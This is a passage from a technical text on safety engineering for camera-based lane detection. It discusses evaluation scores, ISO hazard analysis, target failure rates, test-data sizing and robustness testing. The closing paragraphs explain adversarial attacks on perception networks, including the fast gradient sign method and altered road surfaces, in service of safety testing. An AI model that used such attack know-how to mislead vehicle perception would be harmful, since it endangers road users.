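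A later paper, *LSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2024), supports the main finding. It scores UltraFast and LaneATT in ten simulated drives, using a safety score from 0 to 1. The score depends on how far ahead the network finds both boundaries, how far the middle of the reported lane is from the middle of the true lane, and what the car could hit if it left the lane. In three drives with almost the same F1 scores (0.56, 0.57 and 0.59), the safety scores were 0.13, 0.62 and 0.93.

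In one constructed case, a car travels at 100 km/h, and the network finds the right boundary for 60 m but the left one for only 30 m. Nearly everything it reports is correct, and it finds about 75% of the boundary length it should find. But if the lane ended after those 30 m, the car would still be moving at 65 km/h when it got there, so the safety score is 0. In another case, the network misplaces both boundaries, but the middle of the lane stays almost right. The pixel-style scores are close to 0, while the safety score is 0.95.

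This safety score is itself a formula with chosen thresholds, and nobody has shown that it predicts real crashes. It also ignores other traffic. Its successor, *EPSM* by Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), scores lanes and objects together, so a misplaced lane is penalized more if it contains a vehicle or pedestrian that the car failed to detect.

A modest average loss of accuracy can also hide serious failures. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, shadows, reflections and similar effects lowered the accuracy of lane networks by 5.27% on average. When complete driving systems steered through such scenes in simulation, some of their wrong decisions led to accidents.

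Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, kept the pixel mask but counted errors differently. They argued that five wrong pixels are more dangerous in a cluster than scattered over the image, and most dangerous if the cluster is on the car's path. Their method ignores errors outside a critical region and at the edges of objects. It then slides a square window over the image and reports "unsafe" if the share of wrong pixels in any window exceeds a limit. Checking only small windows is not enough, because in one of their examples no 2 × 2 pixel window has more than 25% errors, but a 3 × 3 window has 44%.

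For lane markings, the critical region makes sense but the rule about edges does not. Beyond 60 m, a line 12 cm wide is at most 2 pixels wide in the image, so all of its pixels are edge pixels. If the network missed the distant line completely, the method would ignore all of these errors. A team that adopts the method has to exempt thin lines from the rule.

The newer three-dimensional formats are scored in metres, but the usual thresholds for OpenLane-V2 are 1, 2 and 3 m, all larger than the 0.8 m the example car has to spare. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that the standard score applies to a whole dataset and does not identify the frames on which the network failed. The paper therefore defines failure for each frame, as an average geometric error above 0.5 m within 25 m of the car.

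ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify which score to use. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) notes that the standard leaves open how to connect a model's performance with the safety of the whole system. For the example car, F1 is good enough for comparing two training runs. Evidence for safety should come from the error in metres in each frame, with a tolerance derived from the hazards, and from simulations in which the network's output steers the car.

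### Networks that report only a path

Some networks turn images directly into a path for the car and need not report lane lines. *Lao Siji* (2026) compares several families of these networks, including ones that score many candidate paths and ones built on language models. The output might be an array of points with a time for each, and its format is no harder to specify than that of a lane boundary.

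Unlike a boundary, a path has many correct positions, so its meaning is harder to specify. In the example frame, the true boundaries 20 m ahead are 2.0 m to the left and 1.5 m to the right. The car is 1.9 m wide, so its middle can pass anywhere between 1.05 m to the left and 0.55 m to the right. The semantic output could be the statement "If the car follows these points, all of it stays within a lane that it may use." To test this statement, the team needs the true lane boundaries, even though the network doesn't output them. A recorded human path can't replace them, because it is only one of many acceptable paths and may cut the corner.

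The meaning can also depend on a command. At a fork, the same image has different correct paths for "left" and "right". The openpilot network in the *Lao Siji* tests has no input for a route, so the researchers passed it each navigation instruction as a request to turn. The specification has to list such commands as inputs.

Software in the car can still reject a path that curves too sharply or jumps between frames, but it can no longer check the width of the lane or whether its boundaries cross. If the path runs 0.6 m to the left of the lane centre, the path may leave room for a cyclist, or the network may have mistaken a tar seam for the line, and the points are the same in both cases. If the path crosses a line, the output does not show whether the network treated the line as dashed or missed it. A formal proof about the path cannot distinguish these cases either.

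Distance scores are a poor guide here too. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the average distance between predicted and recorded paths with results from simulated driving. The rank correlation was −0.36, which has the expected sign but, for so few networks, could easily be chance. A score based on simulating a few seconds of driving along the predicted path reached 0.90 across eight networks. According to *LaWanle* (2026), one reason distance scores are weak is that they reward a network for merely extending the car's current motion. On a straight road, a network could do this without using the camera image.

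Full driving simulations also need scrutiny. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the comfort score of a widely used simulation benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still.

A network can output lane lines as well as the path, as the original openpilot network in Sato and Chen's study did. The steering software then averaged the path with the middle of the predicted lane. Having both outputs makes the width and crossing checks possible again, and a path that runs over a predicted line is a clear warning. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because the network may calculate the path without using the lines it outputs.

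## Finding hazards and setting safety requirements at both levels

A wrong output can make a car leave its lane or have no effect on its path. A hazard analysis identifies which errors can hurt someone, and safety requirements then limit how often the network may make them. For lane markings, the analysis has to start from both the street scene and the data, because either can cause errors.

### From root cause to vehicle behaviour

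ISO 26262 assumes that a car is safe as long as it behaves as specified, so it deals only with faults that make the car deviate from that specification. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the limits of this assumption with potholes. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow down for a pothole, hitting one at full speed is not a malfunction, and the analysis yields no requirement about potholes.

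ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) describes how hazards can arise without a fault. A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in one part of the system. That part then produces a wrong output, called an output insufficiency, which can lead to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. Harm follows only if there is something to hit and nobody regains control in time. ISO acknowledges that an insufficiency could be considered a kind of systematic fault, but keeps the two apart because they need different remedies.

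ISO/PAS 8800 extends the chain back to the sources of an AI system's insufficiency. Its introduction proposes a causal model of these sources, from which developers derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. Abrecht and colleagues call them "safety concerns" and list fourteen. In one of their examples, the training data contains no signs similar to a certain stop sign, so the network fails to recognise it at the roadside and the car does not stop. But if the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the car behaves safely despite the wrong output.

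To decide how much care a hazard needs under ISO 26262, analysts rate its severity from S1 to S3, the driver's exposure to the situation from E1 to E4, and controllability from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible). A table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, or into QM ("quality management"). The table is equivalent to adding the three numbers, where a sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM.

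For lane keeping, Werling and colleagues distinguish between violent and gentle steering errors. No driver can control a violent error, so it requires an ASIL D safety mechanism, but a simple limit on the steering force is enough and doesn't involve the camera. A gentle drift is easy to correct, perhaps C1, which in their view usually leads to QM. However, a drift into oncoming traffic on a country road could be rated S3 and E4, which together with C1 still gives ASIL B (3 + 4 + 1 = 8). A QM rating therefore requires a situation that is less severe or rarer, or the assumption that practically every driver can correct the drift.

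A one-step change in the controllability rating can shift the result by a level. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that carry out such analyses, reports that the models frequently misjudge controllability and tend to leave out details it depends on, such as bends, slippery surfaces and poor visibility.

### Lane departure, starting from the scene

Suppose the example car is in the middle of its lane on a straight, wet road, with the left line 1.75 m away. The sun is 4° above the horizon, slightly to the left of the road's direction. Its reflection is centred 1.4 / tan 4° = 20 m ahead, and the rough asphalt stretches it into a bright vertical streak in the image. At 20 m, the true line is 87.5 columns left of the image centre. If the streak is 67.5 columns left of the centre and the network classifies it as the line, the reported boundary is 1.35 m away, which is 0.4 m too close.

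An error of 0.4 m is only half of the car's spare room, but the lane-keeping system responds to it by steering right to restore the usual distance. A painted line would move left in the image as the car moved over, and the steering would stop, but the streak stays where it is. The sun is so far away that the car's sideways movement does not change the sun's direction. Only turning the car shifts the streak, which reaches 87.5 columns when the car points 0.02 radians (about 1.1°) to the right of the road's direction. The car then keeps that heading until it leaves the lane.

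This calculation assumes that the steering follows only the left line at 20 m. A system that also used the right line would resist the drift. If the sun were on the other side and the steering followed only the right line, the car would drift towards oncoming traffic.

The triggering condition here is low sun on wet asphalt, and the insufficiency is a tendency to confuse bright streaks with paint. A possible root cause is a lack of such scenes in the training data. Werling and colleagues recommend leaving triggers out of the first step, in which the team considers only conditions that affect the consequences of a lane departure, such as speed and oncoming traffic. This keeps the first list short, but low sun belongs on it as well as on the later list of triggers, because it also dazzles the driver who is supposed to correct the drift. A C1 rating for gentle drifts in general is therefore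 probably too optimistic for a drift in low sun.

Old lines left after roadworks reveal a different weakness, a gap in the specification. Suppose a road crew has moved the left line outwards by 0.6 m, and the old line is still visible. The output rule for the example car specifies "the nearest line on the left", so a network that reports the old line follows the rule. More training with labels based on the same rule would only make the network report the old line more consistently. The rule must instead specify the nearest line on the left that is valid for traffic, and the labels must follow the new wording.

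### Lane departure, starting from the array

An analyst who starts from the data asks, for each step between the lens and the network, what happens if a value is missing, late, repeated or different from the values in training. Asking about repeated values identifies the frozen frame as a hazard. The network's output is correct for the frozen array it receives, so the car needs the check for repeated frames rather than better training.

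"Different" applies to the tone curve, which brightens dark areas. If the supplier's update replaces the curve with linear scaling, the contrast between worn paint and asphalt at night falls from 5 levels to 1. Fresh paint with a raw measurement of 1,500 would still be 18 levels brighter than the asphalt. An analyst with only the arrays sees a darker picture in the right format and can't tell whether the change matters. Someone with only the scene list sees "worn paint" and "night" but no tone curve. They find the hazard only by working out together which scenes already have the least contrast.

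Which standard applies to this update depends on the syntactic specification. If it fixes the tone curve, the updated camera deviates from the specification, which is a fault under ISO 26262. If it contains only the image size and the number of bits, the camera still conforms, and the problem is a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448. Abrecht and colleagues list changes of camera and normalisation under "domain mismatch", one of their sources of insufficiencies.

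| Cause | Found from | Why one description is not enough | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun on wet asphalt | Scenes | The array is valid | ISO 21448 |
| Old line beside the valid one | Scenes | The array is valid | ISO 21448 |
| Frozen frame | Arrays | The picture shows an ordinary road | ISO 26262 |
| Lower half of the frame missing | Arrays | No road condition on the list produces it | ISO 26262 |
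| New tone curve hides worn lines at night | Comparison only | The curve is not in the scene list, and the values are valid | Depends on the specification |
| Water film gives paint and asphalt equal values | Comparison only | "Wet" and "worn" are on the list, but not the loss of contrast | ISO 21448 |
| A knock turns the camera by 3° | Comparison only | Road and picture both look normal | Probably ISO 21448 |
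| Two programs use opposite signs for y | Comparison only | The numbers are valid, and so is a boundary on either side | ISO 26262 |

The entry for the turned camera is uncertain because a bent bracket is not an electronic fault, although ISO mentions sensor mounting as a possible concern under ISO 21448. Two teams that work separately and exchange only their finished lists are likely to miss the last four causes. In a joint session, the teams could look for the scene in which each change to the arrays is most harmful, then work out how each scene affects the pixel values.

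### Forty frames

The drift towards the edge of the lane gives the team a time limit. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) and an angle of 0.02 radians, the car moves sideways at 0.6 m/s. It covers the 0.8 m to the edge in 1.33 seconds, during which the camera delivers 40 frames and the car travels 40 m.

Let a missed frame be one in which the network places the boundary more than 0.2 m from its true position without reporting "cannot tell". Suppose it misses 5% of all frames. If each miss were independent of the others, the probability of missing 40 given frames in a row would be

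0.05^40 ≈ 10^−52.

A single stretch of wet road can cause all 40 misses, which makes the drift far more likely than the near-zero probability calculated above. Suppose such stretches make up 5% of the route, and the network misses every frame on them and none elsewhere. Its miss rate is still 5%, but the probability that it misses every frame in a given run of 40 consecutive frames is also close to 5%.

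Between these extremes, the result depends on how often one miss follows another. In every row of the table, the network misses 5% of frames overall.

| Share of missed frames followed by another miss | Probability of missing 40 given frames |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 10^−52 |
| 50% | 10^−13 |
| 90% | 0.0008 |
| 95% | 0.007 |

A team can measure the share in the left column from recordings, but that share also depends on the scene. The sun's streak lasts as long as the road stays wet and runs in the same direction, so nearly every miss in that scene follows another miss. A per-frame rate without scene conditions is therefore weak evidence about lane departures.

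The correction must also start before the fortieth frame, because stopping a sideways movement of 0.6 m/s with a gentle acceleration of 1 m/s² takes another 0.18 m. Subtracting this and the permitted position error of 0.2 m from the 0.8 m leaves 0.42 m, which the car covers in 0.7 seconds. If the software and the steering need 0.2 seconds to respond, 0.5 seconds remain, or 15 frames. If the driver has to make the correction instead, a reaction time of one second would leave the car only 2 cm from the line, even with no position error and a warning at the first missed frame.

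The requirement might then read: "A failure occurs when the network places a boundary 4 to 20 m ahead more than 0.2 m from its true position for more than 15 consecutive frames without reporting 'cannot tell'. Failures shall occur at most once per 1,000 hours of driving in each listed combination of light, road surface and wear." This rate follows Werling and colleagues, who give one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours as an example of a rate that field tests can demonstrate.

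The requirement should count only hours driven in low sun on wet asphalt. If that condition makes up 1% of driving time, a limit of one failure per 1,000 hours of all driving would allow one failure in every 10 hours of the condition. The team also needs to limit how often the network may report "cannot tell", because a network that always reported this would meet the requirement.

The combinations belong to the semantic input space, the frames to the syntactic input space, and the error in metres to the semantic output space. The syntactic output space must include the "cannot tell" code, or the network cannot use the exception.

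### Requirements for stop signs

Hawkins derives requirements for the traffic sign example in a similar way, starting from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, for which the guide gives no figure. The analysis accounts for how many signs the car will encounter, how many frames show each sign, and how far away the car must detect a sign to stop comfortably on a bad road. Hawkins derives three safety requirements for the network and translates them into requirements on its mean average precision. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its reports are correct, and how well its boxes fit the signs in the image.

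| Requirement | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detection and location in 95% of frames with a stop sign within 80 m | Semantic condition, counted in frames | Semantic |
| No false detection "with a probability > 99% per frame" | Semantic condition, counted in frames | Depends on the reading |
| Position within 1.2 m of the true one | No condition | Semantic |
| Mean average precision of at least 0.90 | No condition | Syntactic, since it compares boxes in the image |
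| The same score over ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage | Semantic | Syntactic |

The first requirement has the same weakness as the 5% miss rate for lane lines. At 50 km/h, the example camera would record about 170 frames of a sign within 80 m. A network would meet the requirement if it missed 8 frames of every sign, which would leave the car plenty of frames in which to detect each one, but also if it recognised 19 of every 20 signs in every frame and missed the twentieth completely. To convert the per-frame miss rate into missed signs per 1,000 miles, the team has to know how the missed frames cluster.

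Where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This limit on false detections can be read in two ways, and each would have to be tested differently. If the probability is the confidence score that the network returns, the limit belongs to the syntactic output space, and the network may report a false sign in every frame as long as the score stays at 99% or below. If it is a success rate, the network must avoid false detections in more than 99% of frames. It could still report a false sign in almost 1% of frames, or nearly 1,080 an hour at 30 frames a second. Under either reading, further software must decide when a detection is strong or lasting enough to brake for.

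The requirement on weather and light is also ambiguous, because a score of 0.90 "over" these ranges could apply to each combination or to all of them together. Only a separate score for each combination would expose a network that fails in glare on a rainy day. The 1.2 m tolerance suits a roadside sign, but an error that large would put the example car across its lane line.

### Hands-off driving and the QM rating

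At Level 2 of driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. Alireza Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, analyse a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The function is meant for conditions such as divided highways with clear lane markings. Perception software monitors the quality of the lane boundaries and the shape of the road, among other things, and allows the function only when its confidence is high.

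In the analysed scenario, the car is on a motorway-like road near a motorway, and the software wrongly places it on the motorway. It offers the function and the driver accepts. The car then calculates a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits a vehicle or another object. Under ISO 26262, the ratings are S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6 and give QM. The case is also judged not safety-relevant, because the driver is responsible for using the function only inside the ODD.

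Under ISO 21448, the ratings S2 and C2 are enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed for their example that this risk was too high; they did not measure it. Their example is good evidence that a QM rating should not end the analysis, but not of how dangerous the function is. ISO counts activating a system outside its ODD as misuse by the driver, even if the car should have prevented it. That classification seems a weak basis for a QM rating when the car itself offers the function.

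The lane network can be right in every frame of this scenario, because a country road may have fresh, clear, parallel lines that merit a high score for boundary quality. The mistake is to conclude from clear lines that the road is a motorway. To prevent this, Abbaspour and colleagues propose using satellite positioning, camera and radar together to confirm that the car is inside the ODD.

One of the derived requirements is that at least 99% of decisions about whether the car is inside the ODD must be correct, with no more than one false decision in ten hours. Another is that the software must update its confidence at least five times a second. If each update counts as a decision, there are 180,000 decisions in ten hours, so the 99% limit would allow 1,800 errors while the other limit allows one. If an uninterrupted series of errors counts as one false decision, the two limits measure different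 things, and the requirement has to define both.

### Who sets the target error rate

Werling and colleagues describe the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road. They object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. According to them, ISO 21448 recommends such a breakdown for Level 3 and above but is vague about how to do it, and ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply the missing detail.

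Their own method starts from a formula. For a function that operates continuously, such as lane keeping, the injury rate in a given condition is

share of driving time × rate of lane departures × probability of a collision × probability of an injury.

Suppose a team accepts 10^−8 severe injuries per hour from low sun on wet asphalt, which makes up 1% of driving time. Drivers correct most departures, so 1% end in a collision, and 10% of collisions cause a severe injury. The permitted rate of departures in this condition is

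10^−8 / (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 10^−3 per hour,

or one in 1,000 hours. But if the sun dazzles drivers and 10% of departures end in a collision, the limit becomes one in 10,000 hours, and the lane requirement above is ten times too lax. If nobody corrects the car and every departure ends in a collision, it is one in 100,000 hours.

Field tests of a single component can hardly demonstrate such low rates, so Werling and colleagues rely on several sensors. In an illustrative calculation, three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect the person. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated failure probability of the combination is 1.1 × 10^−5. Testing the combination directly would take about 100,000 encounters to reach the same estimate. The example car has only one camera, so it cannot use this approach.

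Independence between sensors is as doubtful as independence between frames. Werling and colleagues therefore explicitly model shared causes, such as rain that both shortens the detection distance and makes the road slippery. In another illustrative case, where a vehicle partly blocks the lane, the simulated rate of severe injuries was about seven times the limit for the whole system. They responded by limiting the car's speed relative to the neighbouring lane, without changing the network.

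ISO/PAS 8800 omits target rates by design. ISO places hazard and risk analysis outside the document's scope and leaves this work to the vehicle level, under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific standards. ISO also considers detailed product or process requirements impossible, because AI has so many uses in vehicles and changes so quickly. Developers must report where the AI system falls short, and the vehicle team can then narrow the ODD or add a sensor. The omission therefore doesn't make the document incomplete on its own terms, but a team that has received no usable number from the vehicle-level analysis still has no target rate.

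Werling and colleagues limit their objection to Level 3 and above, because at lower levels the driver is there to correct errors. The hands-off case suggests the boundary is less clear. That function is formally Level 2, but a driver whose hands are off the wheel takes longer to respond, and the example car can use up its spare room in 1.33 seconds. For any lane-keeping system, the team should therefore state what share of departures it assumes drivers will correct, and give evidence for that share in each listed condition.

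## Choosing data and testing at both levels

It would take a very long time to demonstrate the lane-keeping requirement by road tests alone. The requirement permits one failure per 1,000 hours in each combination of light, road surface and wear. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, the example car has to drive about 3,000 hours in each combination without a failure. For 45 combinations, that is 135,000 hours. This would take 100 cars 169 days if each drove eight hours a day and the right weather were always available.

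Teams first test the network on stored images, which shows early on which conditions it handles poorly. They turn the semantic grid into data requirements, label every image with its conditions, and report the results for each condition separately. Then they alter the pixel values of the images within each condition and test again.

### From the grid to data requirements

For the traffic sign example, Hawkins groups the data requirements under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The last column shows them adapted to the example car.

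| Criterion | Requirement for traffic signs | Version for lane markings |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent those from the car's own camera | Same tone curve, focal length and mounting height |
| Relevance | All signs in the images exist on British roads | All markings have the meaning that applies where the car will drive |
| Accuracy | The labelled box contains the whole sign, even its hidden parts | The label follows the inner edge of the paint, and hidden stretches carry the status "cannot tell" |
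| Balance | Equal numbers of each type of sign | Equal numbers of each marking type |
| Completeness | Images of every viable combination of weather, light, obstruction and damage | Images of every viable combination in the grid |

The requirements only help if someone checks the data against them. Hawkins's dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes, but the car will drive in Britain. Removing signs that do not exist in Britain satisfies the second requirement, but it does not add British signs that do not exist in Germany.

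Hawkins balances the classes by merging rare warnings about different kinds of wildlife into one class and leaving out some of the plentiful speed limit signs. Merging classes is harmless if the car should respond to all the merged signs in the same way. Merging "solid beside dashed" with "dashed" would also balance a lane dataset, but it would remove the difference that determines who may cross.

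Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes, the total is 74,304, which is more than the number of images in the dataset. The check found too few images with heavy rain, so Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic ones, using simple formulas for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. People then inspect a random sample of the AI-generated images. For lane markings, they should also check that the line has not moved.

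Labelling the conditions takes less work if the car records the date, time and position with each image. These give the height of the sun, and a map gives the curve radius at that position. A person still has to judge how worn the markings are. Each attribute also needs the value "unknown", because images without a weather label may otherwise be counted as dry.

Hawkins divides the data into three sets. The developers train networks on the first and compare candidates on the second, which holds 20% of the images of each class. People outside the development team assemble the third for verification. Video should be split by road and day instead of by frame. Neighbouring frames from the example camera are 0.93 m apart, so a random split would put nearly identical pictures into training and testing, and the network could pass by memorising the road.

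Under ISO/PAS 8800, teams derive test cases from the requirements, classes of equivalent inputs, boundary values and experience of likely errors. For lane markings, a class might be one cell of the grid, and a boundary value might be a line with exactly 50% of its paint left. Hawkins's verification set contains extra images at the extremes of each range, and combinations of conditions that are difficult for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

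Images chosen for their difficulty are good for finding failures, but they are not a random sample of their condition, so the team needs a separate random sample to estimate how often failures occur.

### How many images each condition needs

Suppose the network fails on a share p of the images in one condition, where a failure means placing the boundary more than 0.2 m from its true position without reporting "cannot tell". The probability that it passes n independent images is

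(1 − p)^n.

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. If the network passes all 300 images, its failure rate in that condition is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence. With n images and no failures, the limit is roughly 3/n. One failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and a test that allows one failure needs about 475 images to reach 1%.

Testing all 8,100 combinations in the grid this way takes 2.43 million images, and some combinations would still pass by luck. If the true failure rate were 1% in every combination, the network would pass all 300 images in about 400 of them.

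The calculation also assumes independent images, and 300 consecutive frames are only ten seconds of video. A common correction divides the number of images by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of images from each drive and ρ the correlation between the results for two images from the same drive. With ρ = 0.5, ten drives with 30 images each are worth only about 19 independent images, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 14%. A hundred drives with three images each are worth 150, which gives a limit of 2%. More drives therefore help much more than more frames. A test without failures does not reveal ρ, so the team has to estimate it from other recordings.

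The team can reduce the number of images by requiring 300 of every pair of values, such as "fog and worn paint", instead of 300 of every full combination. This takes fewer images because each one counts towards 21 pairs.

| Each gets 300 images | Minimum number of images |
|---|---|
| Every full combination | 2,430,000 |
| Every triple of values | 30,000 |
| Every pair of values | 7,500 |

The 7,500 images should vary as much as possible instead of repeating the same 25 scenes. If the team spreads them evenly, each of the 45 combinations of light, surface and wear gets about 167 images, enough for a limit of 1.8%. Each of the 300 combinations of light, weather, marking type and wear gets only 25, for a limit of about 11%. A merged result is also an average. If each of ten conditions has the same number of images, and the network fails on 20% of them in one condition and on none in the other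 nine, the merged failure rate is 2%.

Conditions can also be weighted by exposure and risk. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) mentions a reliability model that splits the input space into cells and combines how the system is used with the network's robustness in each cell. Exposure alone is a poor guide. Suppose low sun on wet asphalt makes up 1% of driving, and the network fails on 20% of frames there and 0.1% elsewhere. The weighted average is 0.3%, which looks fine, and a random sample of 300 frames from all driving would contain only about three from those conditions.

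The limit for each condition should therefore depend on the risk. If the team demands 0.1% in the 100 most dangerous combinations, it needs 3,000 images for each of them, and if it accepts 10% in the other 8,000, it needs 30 for each of those. The total is 540,000 images, less than a quarter of the original number.

Simulation can supply images of any combination of conditions, such as a foggy night on a sharp bend with a dirty lens. It is best for finding combinations that the model handles poorly. The team then measures the failure rate for those combinations on real images, because the simulated rate may be far from the real one.

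### Failures behind an average lane score

Public lane datasets do not cover the whole grid. CULane, a standard dataset, has more than 130,000 images, about 72% of which show difficult scenes such as dense traffic or dazzling light. But *SnowyLane* (2025) points out that CULane and the motorway dataset TuSimple lack adverse weather such as snow, and a comparison in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* found no road damage in either. Splitting a CULane score by night, shadow or glare is useful, but it cannot show how well a model handles tar seams or snow.

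That paper's own test set, LanEvil++, has 50,292 simulated images that show the same scenes with and without 14 misleading features, each at five levels of severity. The features fall into four groups: road damage (including repairs and tyre marks), traffic that hides the lines, shadows, and reflections. The researchers trained seven networks on 40,000 simulated images without these features, then tested them on both versions of the scenes.

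On ordinary scenes, the networks GANet and CLRNet had almost the same F1 scores, 83.25% and 83.40%. With the misleading features, GANet's score fell to 68.64% and CLRNet's to 73.89%. Someone choosing by the ordinary scores would have had little reason to prefer CLRNet.

Accuracy, the share of lane points within 20 pixels of the true line, fell by about 5 percentage points on average. It fell by 2.5 points at the mildest level and by 19 at the most severe, where the F1 score fell by 34 points.

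Road damage lowered accuracy the least, by 2.6 points on average. However, when openpilot steered through selected scenes, road damage made the car deviate by more than 0.285 m within 2.5 seconds in 92% of frames. Openpilot uses its own network, so the two results are compatible, but they show that the accuracy figures are a poor guide to steering. LMDrive, a driving system based on a language model, deviated this far in 77.5% of cases with misleading features and 11.25% without.

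In one trial, two misleading features together lowered GANet's accuracy by an average of 8.9 points, compared with 7.5 for one. This is somewhat encouraging for a team that can test only pairs of conditions, but the trial used only 100 images for each pair of feature groups.

An earlier version of the benchmark included a check on 1,400 real images to see how far such results hold for real roads. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024, *LanEvil*) selected the images from recordings of motorways and urban roads and labelled them by hand. The table compares the network LaneATT on simulated and real images.

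| Misleading feature | Loss of accuracy, simulated images | Loss of accuracy, real images |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.4 points | 7.5 points |
| Traffic hiding the lines | 2.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Shadows | 6.6 points | 13.6 points |
| Reflections | 7.6 points | 12.8 points |

Shadows and reflections were the most harmful groups in both simulated and real images, but the losses on real images were about two to three times as large. Part of the difference may come from the networks, because the one tested on real images was a deeper version of LaneATT and was trained on TuSimple instead of simulated images. Even so, a team should not use a loss measured in simulation directly in a safety argument.

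Moving a network from one dataset to another can cost even more. The F1 scores in the next table also belong to LaneATT.

| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | LanEvil++ | LanEvil++, after further training on its ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 96.8% | 48.3% | 62.9% |
| CULane | 76.7% | 56.0% | 68.4% |
| LLAMAS | 93.7% | 58.3% | 67.0% |

The network with the highest score on its own dataset had the lowest on LanEvil++. The paper describes the gap between simulated and real images as comparatively small, mainly because the further training lowered scores on the original datasets by only 0.5 to 1.4 points. That seems to understate the gap, given a drop of up to 48 points, though some of the drop comes from the misleading features rather than the simulation. Networks trained only on simulated images scored 5 to 7 points lower on the real datasets than networks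 trained on real images.

Rankings can change with the weather too. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) compares 11 models that plan a car's path, under clean conditions and nine kinds of image corruption. With noise or overexposure, the ranking stayed close to the clean one. Under snow, 17 of the 55 pairs of models swapped order, with one model rising from seventh to second and another falling from sixth to last. These models do not report lane lines, but a team that picks a lane network by its clean score also risks choosing one that ranks lower in bad weather.

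Results for separate conditions can also mislead if the labels are too coarse. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset of driving videos with artificial corruptions, has ten scenarios, three of them at night. All three show cities under cloudy skies, so a "night" result applies only to those conditions and not, for example, to an unlit country road. The dataset's documentation states this limit.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends reporting performance by weather, light, visibility and severity, with curves instead of single values. For the example car, the curves could plot the position error in metres against the share of paint left, with one curve for day and one for night.

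### Altering the arrays within a condition

Once the team has results for each condition, it can test changes that no attribute in the grid describes. It adds noise or blur to the images from one condition, shifts their brightness or compresses them more strongly, then measures how far the reported boundary moves. The true boundary stays in place because the scene has not changed.

The team has to run these tests in every condition, because noise that is harmless in one can change the network's output in another. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels is a sixth of the contrast of a fresh line 60 levels brighter than the asphalt, but twice the contrast of a worn line 5 levels brighter. If the team adds noise only to pictures taken at noon, it will overestimate the network's robustness at night, when the camera raises its gain and produces more noise.

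The strength of the change should match what the camera can produce. In an experiment on railway tracks, Sahu and Carlan added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average overlap between the reported and true regions fell from 58% to under 5%. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, this noise is about 25 levels out of 255. A network that fails at 25 levels may still be safe if the camera's noise never exceeds 5 levels, but such a steep fall is a reason to test the values in between.

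Hawkins increased artificial haze step by step until the sign network no longer met its requirement of 0.90. The selected network met it up to a haze level of 0.5. The aim was to show that the network recognises stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. But a haze level is a setting in image-processing software, so someone still has to find out what visibility in metres it corresponds to and how well people recognise signs at that distance.

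Random noise rarely hits the values that matter most to a network, whereas an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to cause an error. One early method, the fast gradient sign method, calculates for every value in the array whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error. It then shifts all values by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

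change = ε × sign(gradient of the error).

With ε = 2 levels, the Euclidean distance between the example camera's original and altered frames is about 3,300. Ordinary noise puts two frames of an unchanging road more than twice as far apart, so a person would hardly notice the change. In Sahu and Carlan's experiment, a repeated version of this method made a sign recognition network mistake 26% of the altered images for stop signs.

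Seshia and colleagues argue that not every adversarial example for a network leads to harm in the complete system. An altered frame that moves the boundary by 0.5 m for a thirtieth of a second hardly affects the example car. To cause a lane departure, the error must last more than 15 frames, and changing those frames digitally would require access to the camera's data stream. The test can still show how close an ordinary frame is to an error.

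A network that resists small changes to the input array may not resist changes on the road. Zhang and colleagues tried adversarial training, which adds images with such small array changes to the training data. Accuracy on scenes with shadows, reflections and the other misleading features was 1.45 points lower than with ordinary training. Their own method takes image regions that a network had wrongly attended to and copies them into other training images. It raised accuracy by 3.76 points.

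Altering the road surface can mislead a network without any access to its data, as the patch did in Sato and Chen's simulations. A person may see only a stained or repaired surface, with the lane lines in their usual place.

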